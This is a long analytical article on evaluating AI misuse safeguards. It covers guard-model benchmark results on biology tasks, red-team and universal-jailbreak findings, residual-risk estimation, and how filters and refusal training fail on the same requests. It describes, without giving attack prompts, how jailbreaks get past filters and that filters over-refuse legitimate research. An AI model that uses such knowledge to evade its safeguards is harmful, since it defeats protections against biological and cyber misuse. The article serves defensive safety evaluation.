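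Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more complicated arrangement. Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, allowed those below 0.3, and for the rest checked the model's response before releasing it. With this version, the model answered 40 harmful prompts, up from 17 with the simple filter, but left only 10 safe prompts unanswered, down from 27. The simple filter was stricter, so to compare the designs fairly, the researchers raised its threshold until it too left 10 safe prompts unanswered. The model then answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% under the complicated version. Tuning the complicated version as well lowered its rate to 3.9%.

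They had chosen those thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the results, which usually makes a filter look better than it will be in use. So they also tuned both designs on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of safe prompts to go unanswered, and tested them on the other 40%. In that test, 14% of safe prompts went unanswered, and the two designs performed identically. One split of a small data set can't settle which design is better, but the result shows why a buyer should ask whether the vendor chose the threshold before or after seeing the test data.

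### Six open guard models on biology tasks

An ordinary reader could judge the prompts used to test Jev. Dangerous biology can be much harder to recognise, and in August 2026 LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reported how six filters with public weights performed on it. The test used 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the benchmark in which commercial services refused more legitimate tasks than dangerous ones. LatchBio pasted the contents of each task's data files into the prompt, ran each filter three times and took the majority verdict.

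| Filter | Red-team tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 9% | 12% |

A filter that worked at random would block about the same share of each kind of task, so the difference between the columns matters more than either column alone. Only Llama Guard 4 blocked a clearly larger share of the dangerous tasks than of the routine ones. The other three blocked a larger share of the routine tasks, by margins that ranged from slight to large. *WildGuard* blocked 11 of the 40 routine tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard blocked 14.

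Shieldstral gives a continuous score, so LatchBio could also check whether a better threshold would have helped. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen dangerous task higher than a randomly chosen routine one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every dangerous task scores above every routine one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

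The seven made-up cyber requests in the earlier table of thresholds show how to calculate the AUC. The three harmful ones scored 0.45, 0.75 and 0.97, and the four harmless ones scored 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60. Pairing each harmful request with each harmless one gives 12 pairs. The harmful request has the higher score in every pair except 0.45 and 0.60, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41, meaning that in most pairs it rated the routine task as more dangerous than the threat. Its average score was 0.005 for the threats and 0.072 for the routine tasks, and it gave its highest score to a routine request for tools to edit the *Salmonella* genome. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the threats will block even more of the legitimate work.

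LatchBio concludes that Shieldstral's ordering is backwards, but 73 tasks are too few to establish that. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from about 0.28 to 0.54, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. The safer conclusion is that Shieldstral showed no ability to tell these threats from routine work. Llama Guard 4's advantage is uncertain for the same reason. The confidence intervals are 59% to 87% for the share of threats it caught and 40% to 69% for the share of routine tasks it refused.

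The reasons the filters gave are also discouraging. Llama Guard 4 has a category that includes biological weapons. Across the repeated runs, it applied that category to legitimate research 34 times and to actual threats three times. It flagged the threats as "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. If so, the same threat without a script might get through, and the 76% would not hold for another product. Evaluators should record the reason for each block where the filter provides one, since a filter that blocks the right request for an irrelevant reason may not do so again.

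*WildGuard* sometimes responded to long genetic sequences with repeated phrases or invented sequences instead of a verdict. An evaluator has to decide before the test how to count these responses, and should match how the real service handles an unreadable verdict. Counting them all as blocks would give a good score to a filter that had stopped working.

The test was hard for the filters. Developers built most of them for general safety, not specialised biology. Only Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard received a written biosecurity policy, while the others applied their own categories. None could use software to analyse a sequence. The dangerous tasks hide their purpose, as in the original benchmark, so we can infer little from the results about how the filters handle plain requests for a weapon. The results also don't show how well the private filters at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work.

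LatchBio also has a commercial interest, because it sells software to biologists, who lose time when filters block their work. The tasks come from its own benchmark. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, but someone without that interest should repeat the test with more tasks. At least one published figure also needs correcting. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall score of roughly 28%, but if Nemotron caught 9% of the threats and accepted 88% of the routine work, it was right on about 38 of 73 tasks, or 52%, compared with 40 for a filter that accepted everything.

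Even with these reservations, a company planning to put one of these filters in front of a permissive model with strong biology skills would have no evidence that the filter worked. The company would need to run its own test, with the policy and file types its product will use.

### Tests by people trying to defeat the filter

Fixed test sets measure how a filter handles requests written in advance, but a determined attacker who is blocked will try something else. Developers therefore pay people to attack the system before release (red-teaming). The most important result is usually whether anyone found a universal jailbreak.

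Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty for the cyber filter. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Other outside organisations also failed to find one that worked for long tasks carried out by agents. AISI made progress towards one during a brief initial testing window but hadn't finished by launch. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's broader claim that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on the models without finding a universal jailbreak. That claim can be true, but it leaves out the progress AISI had made.

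Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is a useful check on attacks that anyone can copy, but weaker evidence about new ones, since a developer can train a classifier on every public technique. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against the system for up to 400 turns at a time and found Fable 5 more resistant than its earlier public models, though most of the tasks in that test were simple. In the system card, Anthropic summed up its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

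Later results are broadly consistent with that, though the wording of the claims has changed. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so an assessor shouldn't infer a miss rate of under 1% for attacks in general. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed with Anthropic that they were extremely strong.

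In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, referring to the top level of a five-level scale it had proposed since its June statement. The scale adds up scores for how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that works on everything but takes a specialist months to find would lose points for being hard to obtain, so it might not count as critical. The scale is more informative about danger than the word "universal", but the September statement rules out less than the June one. Comparing the two models would also require knowing whether testers found any jailbreaks one level below critical.

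AISI has the most experience with such tests, and its results are less reassuring. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI added that automated attacks can produce universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

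The same report describes real progress. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's protection against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. A system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The widely quoted 40-fold increase comes from comparing these two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as one "between model generations", which suggests a general trend.

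In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI's red team calls the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric." He reports that one system took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company therefore can't take a long attack time in biology as evidence that its filter will hold up in cybersecurity or fraud. Attack times also varied among recent systems from different companies, from about 30 minutes for some to about five hours for others. In some cases, AISI found that a system answered harmful requests in a protected area without any jailbreak.

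AISI attributes the improvement mainly to companies' work on safeguards rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, differences in model ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Developers can't expect an upgraded model to compensate for a weak filter. An upgrade may even make the filter weaker by comparison if the new model understands a language or code that the classifier doesn't.

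Hours from different tests aren't interchangeable either, because testers have different levels of access. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and access to its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. An expert with that access may learn more in a day than a bounty hunter does in a month. Seven hours of work by AISI therefore can't be compared directly with 1,000 hours of public bounty work, and a report that gives only the hours leaves out most of what a reader needs.

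Nearly all of these tests, including those on Fable 5, involved models that also had refusal training, which can make a large difference. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If those requests reached both models, Sol would help with nearly five times as many as Astra. A developer that puts an equally good filter on a permissive model shouldn't expect it to withstand an attack for as long as a system with both safeguards. The developer has to run the test with the permissive model in place.

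### When testers find nothing

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to break a filter and all of them fail. If each attempt had the same probability *p* of success and none affected the others, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this result comes from setting the expression equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the testers could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts is a quick way to get nearly the same answer. It takes about 3,000 failures to support a claim of less than one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for less than one in 10,000.

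Even with an upper limit of 1%, an attacker who can make many attempts may be likely to succeed. If the true rate were 1%, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If it were 0.1%, the chance would still be 26%. A single success is enough if it is a universal jailbreak, because the attacker can reuse and share it.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but in red-teaming they aren't. One tester's attempts are usually variations on a few ideas, so 300 of them may amount to only a dozen separate tests, and the real uncertainty is larger than the calculation shows. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success may be much higher in the last hour than in the first. And the people who attack the product after release may be more skilled, better funded or more numerous than the testers.

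Hours are even harder to interpret than attempts. In the best case, each of the 1,000 hours in Fable 5's bounty would be an independent trial by an equally skilled person. The same rule would then give an upper limit of 0.3% per hour, or about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. If outsiders spent 10,000 hours attacking the public product, the bounty result would be compatible with as many as 30 successes. The real number could well be zero, but the bounty can't establish that. Because its hours weren't independent, the result is somewhat weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

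How much a null result should change an assessor's mind depends on how likely the test was to find a weakness that was really there. Say the assessor starts out 95% sure that a universal jailbreak exists, given that AISI has found one in every system it tested. If the test had a 50% chance of finding it and found nothing, the probability falls only to about 90%:

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90

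If the test had a 95% chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 49%. These starting figures are guesses, but any sensible choice leads to the conclusion that a short test by people of unknown skill is weak evidence of safety.

An evaluator can estimate the strength of a test by including a system with a weakness the developer knows about, such as an older version of the filter, without telling the testers which system it is. If the testers miss that weakness, their failure to find a new one is only weak evidence that none exists. The choice of attacks also needs scrutiny. In a case study of monitors for AI agents that AISI published in November 2026, the way evaluators selected attacks could make the results misleading.

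A developer who reports that nobody broke the filter should say what would have counted as breaking it, who tried, what access and rewards they had, and whether anyone came close. The developer should also say which version of the filter the testers attacked and whether it changed during the test. Partial successes deserve particular attention because a team that ran out of time halfway to a jailbreak, or another attacker, may finish it with another week of work. Davies says AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress.

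## Estimating the risk that remains

A miss rate describes requests, but a decision about release has to be about harm. A filter that misses 5% of harmful requests leaves little risk if few people ask and the answers barely help them. The same filter leaves a great deal if thousands of people ask and one answer is enough to start an attack. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with every safeguard running, and an assessor can estimate it by multiplying five terms:

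residual risk per year = *N* × *k* × *g* × *u* × *D*

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | People who would try in a year | Judgement, informed by police and intelligence records |
| *k* | Attempts that each of them makes | Mostly judgement, since a service's logs show only the attempts that somebody noticed |
| *g* | Chance that an attempt gets the help it needs | Largely measurable, by testing the filter and the model together |
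| *u* | How much that help adds to the chance of success | Partly measurable, in trials with volunteers |
| *D* | Harm if the attempt succeeds | Past cases for fraud and ransomware, judgement for attacks without precedent |

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 200 people a year want to write ransomware and each makes two attempts. Five percent of attempts get help, which raises the chance of a successful attack by one percentage point each time. A successful attack costs the victim $1 million. Of the 400 attempts, 20 get help, which leads to an expected 0.2 additional attacks and $200,000 in losses a year.

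In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic concluded that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because there are no solid statistics to base an estimate on. It instead set itself a qualitative standard of finding the most likely routes to such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. The lack of solid statistics applies to *N* and *D*, but a developer can test *g* and, with more effort, *u*. The formula shows how much a change in either of these matters even when the total is uncertain.

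The value of *u* also depends on what people could do without the model. In 2025, Anthropic counted any harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. In June 2026, it proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks that compares the jailbroken model with whatever is widely available now, including weaker AI models. The newer baseline gives a lower *u* for the same answer. It works for measuring what one more release adds. But if every developer uses it, each can truthfully report that its model adds little to what the others provide, even if the models together have added a lot since 2023.

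### What refusal is worth

When a single answer is enough to do harm, the chance that help gets through has two parts:

*g* = *m* × *c*

Here *m* is the filter's miss rate and *c* is the share of missed requests that the model complies with. For a model that never refuses, *c* is 1, so the remaining risk equals *m*.

The table follows 1,000 harmful requests through a filter that misses 5% of them.

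| Model behind the filter | Complies with, out of all 1,000 | Complies with, out of the 50 missed | Chance that help gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and fails independently of the filter | 200 | 10 | 1% |
| Refuses, but tends to fail on the same requests | 200 | 30 | 3% |
| Never refuses | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A test with the filter off can't distinguish the first two models, because both comply with 20% of harmful requests. But the second complies with 60% of the requests the filter would miss and only 18% of those it would block. In the ransomware example, the expected loss is $40,000 a year with the first model, $120,000 with the second and $200,000 with the third.

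By these figures, the developer of a permissive model would have to lower its filter's miss rate on harmful requests from 5% to make up for the missing refusals. The rate would have to fall to 1% if a refusing model would have failed independently of the filter, or to 3% if it would have failed on the same requests.

An evaluator can estimate *c* from the matched runs with the filter off and on, but needs a large test set. At a 5% miss rate, a thousand harmful requests yield 50 misses. If the model complies with 30 of those, the 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from 46% to 72%, so the chance that help gets through is between 2.3% and 3.6%, even if the miss rate is exactly 5%. A hundred requests would yield about five misses, too few to distinguish a model that fails independently of the filter from one that doesn't.

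### Why a filter and a model fail on the same requests

Real filters and models do fail together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B and to several filters, each set to flag 1% of harmless conversations. When the requests stated their purpose directly, the model answered 71 of them, or 11%. If the failures were independent, it should also have answered about 11% of the requests that each filter missed. The published rates imply roughly the following:

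| Filter | Requests missed | Answered by the model, if independent | Answered by the model, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 144 | 16 | 46 (32%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 74 | 8 | 22 (30%) |
| *WildGuard* | 83 | 9 | 19 (23%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 170 | 19 | 43 (25%) |

Multiplying the two separate rates would have underestimated the number of harmful answers by a factor of two to three. Karne attributes much of the overlap to the model and the filters both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. The study covers one-message requests in English. It counts a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries, so the 11% is higher than a single try would give.

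Karne recommends scoring a filter only on requests the model would answer, because blocking a request the model would refuse anyway adds no protection. If the model never refuses, every harmful request counts, so the filter's ordinary miss rate is the right measure.

Some of the overlap in what safeguards miss may come from the requests themselves. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked each separately. The safeguards tended to let through the same harmful subjects. But when they ran one attack twice against the model with no safeguards, the two runs agreed just as closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Some subjects are easier to get help with than others. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, adjusting for this removed 71% of the association. Buying a second safeguard from another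 company therefore doesn't make it independent, because both may fail on the same requests.

They also give the exact formula for the chance that two safeguards fail on the same request, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures:

*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With failure rates of 5% and 20%, the square root is about 0.087, so a correlation of 0.23 is enough to raise the chance of a double failure from 1% to 3%. That correlation is half the highest possible value for these two rates, 0.46, at which the model complies with everything the filter misses. Since 0.23 may still sound weak, a developer who reports a "low" correlation should report the double failures too.

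Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated failures make a second safeguard less valuable but not worthless. In the example, refusals that often fail alongside the filter still prevent 20 of the 50 harmful answers. The safest way to measure the remaining risk is to test the assembled system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed instead combined separate measurements of each safeguard, they underestimated the risk in every comparison with enough data to judge. They also underestimated false alarms, estimating 60% when the measured figure was 83%.

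### How reliability engineers count safeguards

The chemical industry has a standard method for estimating the combined effect of safeguards, called layers of protection analysis. It combines the frequency of the event that could start an accident, the probability that each layer of protection fails, and the severity of the result, according to *Overview of conditional modifiers* from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The residual-risk formula above has the same structure.

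An analyst using this method can multiply failure probabilities only if the layers are independent. In a presentation, HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that this assumption doesn't hold when there is significant dependence between failures. It gives the example of an operator who is supposed to be a separate layer but relies on a sensor from the plant's ordinary control system. If that sensor fails, the operator has no reason to act.

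The rule, applied strictly, would give a model's refusals no credit until someone had shown that they were independent of the filter. The estimate in the example would then be 5%, the same as for a permissive model. With full credit, it would be 1%. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, a journal article on chemical and gas installations, describes assuming independence as potentially too optimistic and ignoring a partly dependent layer as too pessimistic. The answer lies between 1% and 5%, and finding it requires measuring *c*.

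To allow for common-cause failures, engineers often use a number called the beta factor, β. It is the probability that whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the other. For two similar safeguards that each fail with probability *p*:

*P*(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause (a β of 10%), both fail in about 11 cases in 10,000, and ten of those come from the common cause. Removing the shared weakness would then prevent many more joint failures than slightly improving each safeguard.

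*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have stopped. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. When a judge was paired with fixed text-matching rules, both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Different kinds of safeguard can therefore fail almost independently. This result may not hold in use, however, because the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection from an unfamiliar field, and no attacker was trying to defeat either safeguard.

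Beta factors also differ between installations, and SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers methods for setting them for each plant. The developer of an AI service likewise has to set its own beta factor, because Yang's 0.46 describes one pair of judges and one set of actions.

### Repeated attempts

A person whose request fails can ask again. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the service closes an account after three blocks, the person has to succeed within the first three tries, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The same calculation for the two refusing models gives:

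| Chance per try | Within 20 tries | Before the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (never refuses) | 64% | 14% |
| 3% (refuses, failures overlap) | 46% | 9% |
| 1% (refuses, failures independent) | 18% | 3% |

These figures hold only if the account rule counts the model's refusals as well as the filter's blocks. The rule also works only if a banned person doesn't return with a new account. Seven accounts with three tries each bring the chance of success with the permissive model back to 66%.

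Real tries, like red-team attempts, aren't independent. Someone who sends the same text 20 times still has a 5% chance if the filter always gives the same verdict, while someone who learns from each block may do better than 64%. An assessor can use the figure for independent tries as a middle case, but not as an upper limit.

Closing accounts quickly also affects harmless users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a person who sends 1,000 legitimate requests can expect four blocks and has roughly a three-in-four chance of getting at least three. A rule as strict as the one in the table would drive away many regular customers unless old blocks expired or someone reviewed the blocks.

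### Projects that need many answers

Some harms take far more than one answer. Suppose a project needs 30 of them and the filter is the only safeguard. A narrow jailbreak unlocks three of the answers, while a universal one works on all 30 with a 90% chance per try. On average, the person would need:

| Situation | Tries | Blocks along the way |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 600 | 570 |
| Narrow jailbreak | 543 | 513 |
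| Universal jailbreak | 33 | 3 |

Without a jailbreak, or with a narrow one, the person triggers hundreds of blocks, so even a lenient account rule would stop them. A universal jailbreak reduces the number of blocks to about what a biology student might trigger through bad luck.

The chance of getting all 30 answers on the first try is 0.05³⁰, or about one in 10³⁹. This figure is misleading as a measure of safety because it assumes the 30 attempts are independent, when one universal jailbreak would work for all of them. For a long project, *g* is roughly the chance that the person finds or obtains such a jailbreak while they need it.

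Anthropic's public challenge on an early version of its classifiers gives some idea of how hard it is to get past a filter repeatedly. Of 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four did so on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. Even after succeeding on seven questions, they needed at least three hours of active work for the eighth. So a universal jailbreak may still need adapting to each new question.

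Developers also find and repair jailbreaks, which limits how long people can use them. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, someone who needed advice every day for two months would go without it most of the time. But if jailbreaks were available one day in ten, in five-day stretches, there would be about seven stretches a year, and a two-month project would probably overlap with at least one. Someone who could ask most of their questions in that time would lose little. Anthropic considers such short bursts of help less useful than sustained advice but says it isn't sure.

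An answer obtained through a jailbreak may also be worse than one from an unguarded model. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group wrote clearly better plans, while the jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group. With eight people per group and a single jailbreak, the study can't justify a general discount on *u*. A discount also wouldn't apply when the filter breaks down, because a permissive model then gives everyone its full-quality answers.

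### How much the help adds

Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

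Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate without AI by the ends of that interval gives a success rate with AI between 1.6% and 17%, so *u* could be anything from minus 5 to plus 11 percentage points.

Other results in the trial point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They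 chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but few did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A regulator who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" would be seriously mistaken.

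The participants also used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have overtaken. In the trial, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models or more experienced users could change both findings. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find, so success rates for both groups would probably be lower in real projects.

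### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could build one by combining red-team results with estimates of uplift and response time. The hypothetical developer must show that an AI assistant keeps the expected harm from beginners below a set limit. The paper defines an attempt as a person with little experience and less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

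The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of such a project. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person obtains and how long it takes. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer only notes when a ban would have happened and adds the time that a separate team needs to get a new account. The result is a curve, *E*(*r*), showing how much longer it takes to get *r* answers because of the safeguards.

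Next, the developer estimates the chance of success after a given time with an unguarded assistant and shifts that curve later by *E*(*r*). Someone who would have made *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per week reaches the same chance of success, but later:

*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

Experts also estimate how long would-be attackers are willing to spend, written as a distribution *f*(*t*). With *a* attempts per year and damage *D* per success, the yearly risk is:

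risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this once for the guarded assistant and once for a world without the assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (For the world without it, the published equation contains the curve for the unguarded assistant, evidently by mistake.)

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why the time matters. Suppose that anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and that fewer people persist the longer it takes:

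| Situation | Weeks of work | People who would persist | Success per attempt | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 3% | 0.3% | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 30% | 3.0% | 2.7 points |
| Filter and refusals | 25 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Filter alone | 15 | 20% | 2.0% | 1.7 points |

In this example, removing the refusals cuts the extra work from 15 weeks to five, a factor of three, but the added risk rises more than eightfold. The safeguards work by making people give up, and many who would quit before week 25 are still trying at week 15. A developer therefore can't assume that the risk merely doubles when the red-team time halves.

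Finally, the developer has to notice when a safeguard stops working and respond. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because attackers need time to finish their projects. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act before then.

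The method follows the five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, then lists the safeguards. It gathers evidence that they work, preferably with help from outsiders, and plans regular reassessment. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The principles distinguish safeguards on the system's behaviour from those that control access and those that keep the others working over time. This distinction is useful here because a permissive model has lost only one safeguard from the first group.

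Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they consider an uncertain model better than none. The model is most useful for comparisons such as the one in the table, where the unknown number of attempts and the unknown damage cancel out.

### Where the argument weakens without refusals

The example system combines refusal training with input and output classifiers, identity checks, bans, a jailbreak bounty and rapid repairs. If the model rarely refuses, several steps of the argument need new evidence.

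The red-team curve is the most obvious. Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones, so a curve measured on a model that refuses can't support the release of one that doesn't. The curve may change shape as well as height. If the model also refuses, someone who has beaten the filter may still have to persuade it to answer each new question, whereas with the filter alone, the first success may take nearly all the time.

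Bans and repairs also depend heavily on the filter. In the example, the developer bans people after repeated suspicious requests and retrains the system partly on jailbreaks that the output classifier catches. If a classifier misses a harmful exchange, it doesn't block it, and the developer gets no evidence from the classifier for a ban or a repair. As with the shared sensor in the chemical plant, counting the filter, the bans and the repairs as three independent safeguards would overstate the protection. A model's refusals can provide a separate signal if the service records them.

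The simulation of a sudden failure assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like a helpful-only model. If only the filter has failed, this assumption is pessimistic for a model with refusal training, which gives the estimate a safety margin. That margin is lost for a permissive model, because it would behave roughly as assumed.

Timing is also a concern, because one month for the response is enough only if it begins soon after the failure. At Anthropic, a wrong setting kept the biology classifiers off its human-feedback platforms for 11 months, nearly four times as long as the three months in the simulation. Clymer and colleagues argue that safeguards will stay in place partly because no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove them, but Anthropic's failure involved no outsider. A developer with a single filter should add evidence that it would detect such a mistake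 within days.

Clymer and colleagues also say that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, because the developer has no time to respond. This problem affects any system, but it is worse for a permissive one, because the model answers a harmful request as soon as the filter misses it. For such harms, the assessor should go back to *g* = *m* × *c*, with *c* equal to 1, and judge whether the miss rate alone is acceptable.

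Whether the model refuses doesn't affect the estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do. A red-team test is easier to interpret with a permissive model, because if a red-teamer fails, the filter must have stopped them.

### A range for one service

Suppose a developer wants to offer a permissive model with strong biology skills behind a filter. The assessor gives each term a range intended to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The numbers are again made up, but the upper end of the range for *u* comes from Hong and colleagues' trial. The lower end is just above zero because nobody should count on an AI model to hinder attackers.

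| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year (*N* × *k*) | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of getting sustained help (*g*) | 5% | 30% |
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Harm per success (*D*) | $10 million | $1 billion |

Multiplying all the low values gives $5,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives $600 million. This range is too wide, because all four terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the terms vary independently and each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for the product is about $80,000 to $39 million a year. The terms may not be independent, because a model that gives better help may also attract more attackers. If so, the upper end should be higher.

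A single figure from the middle of this range, about $1.7 million, would look far more certain than it is. Even layers of protection analysis, which draws on decades of industrial data, is meant to give only the right order of magnitude in its basic form, according to AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis*.

More testing of the filter would hardly narrow the range. Even if the assessor knew *g* exactly and it lay in the middle of its range, the result would still run from about $90,000 to $34 million, because most of the uncertainty comes from *D* and *u*. But *g* is the term the developer controls, and reducing it lowers both ends of the range. If the model also refused, and complied with only 20% of what got past the filter, both ends would fall by a factor of five, to about $15,000 and $8 million. If the same jailbreak defeated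 both the filter and the model, the range would stay at $80,000 to $39 million.

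## Adding protection beyond the filter

When the estimated risk is too high, the developer can make the filter stricter or add another safeguard. An added safeguard helps only with the harmful requests that the filter misses, so the assessor should find out why the filter misses them before choosing a safeguard.

| Measure | What it can stop that the filter misses | Main cost | When it fails along with the filter | If the weights become public |
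|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier with the same policy | Some unusual wordings | Computing, delay and more false alarms | The policy leaves out the subject | Each host decides whether to run it |
| Refusal training | Subjects outside the policy, and traffic that bypasses the filter | Refusals of legitimate work | The same wording misleads both | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Filtering of training data | Requests that depend on the missing knowledge | Weaker help for legitimate research | The user supplies the knowledge in a form the filter can't read | Lasts, and is harder to reverse |
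| Trusted access | Requests from people who fail the vetting | Delay, loss of privacy and excluded users | A thief uses an account that skips the filter | Ends |
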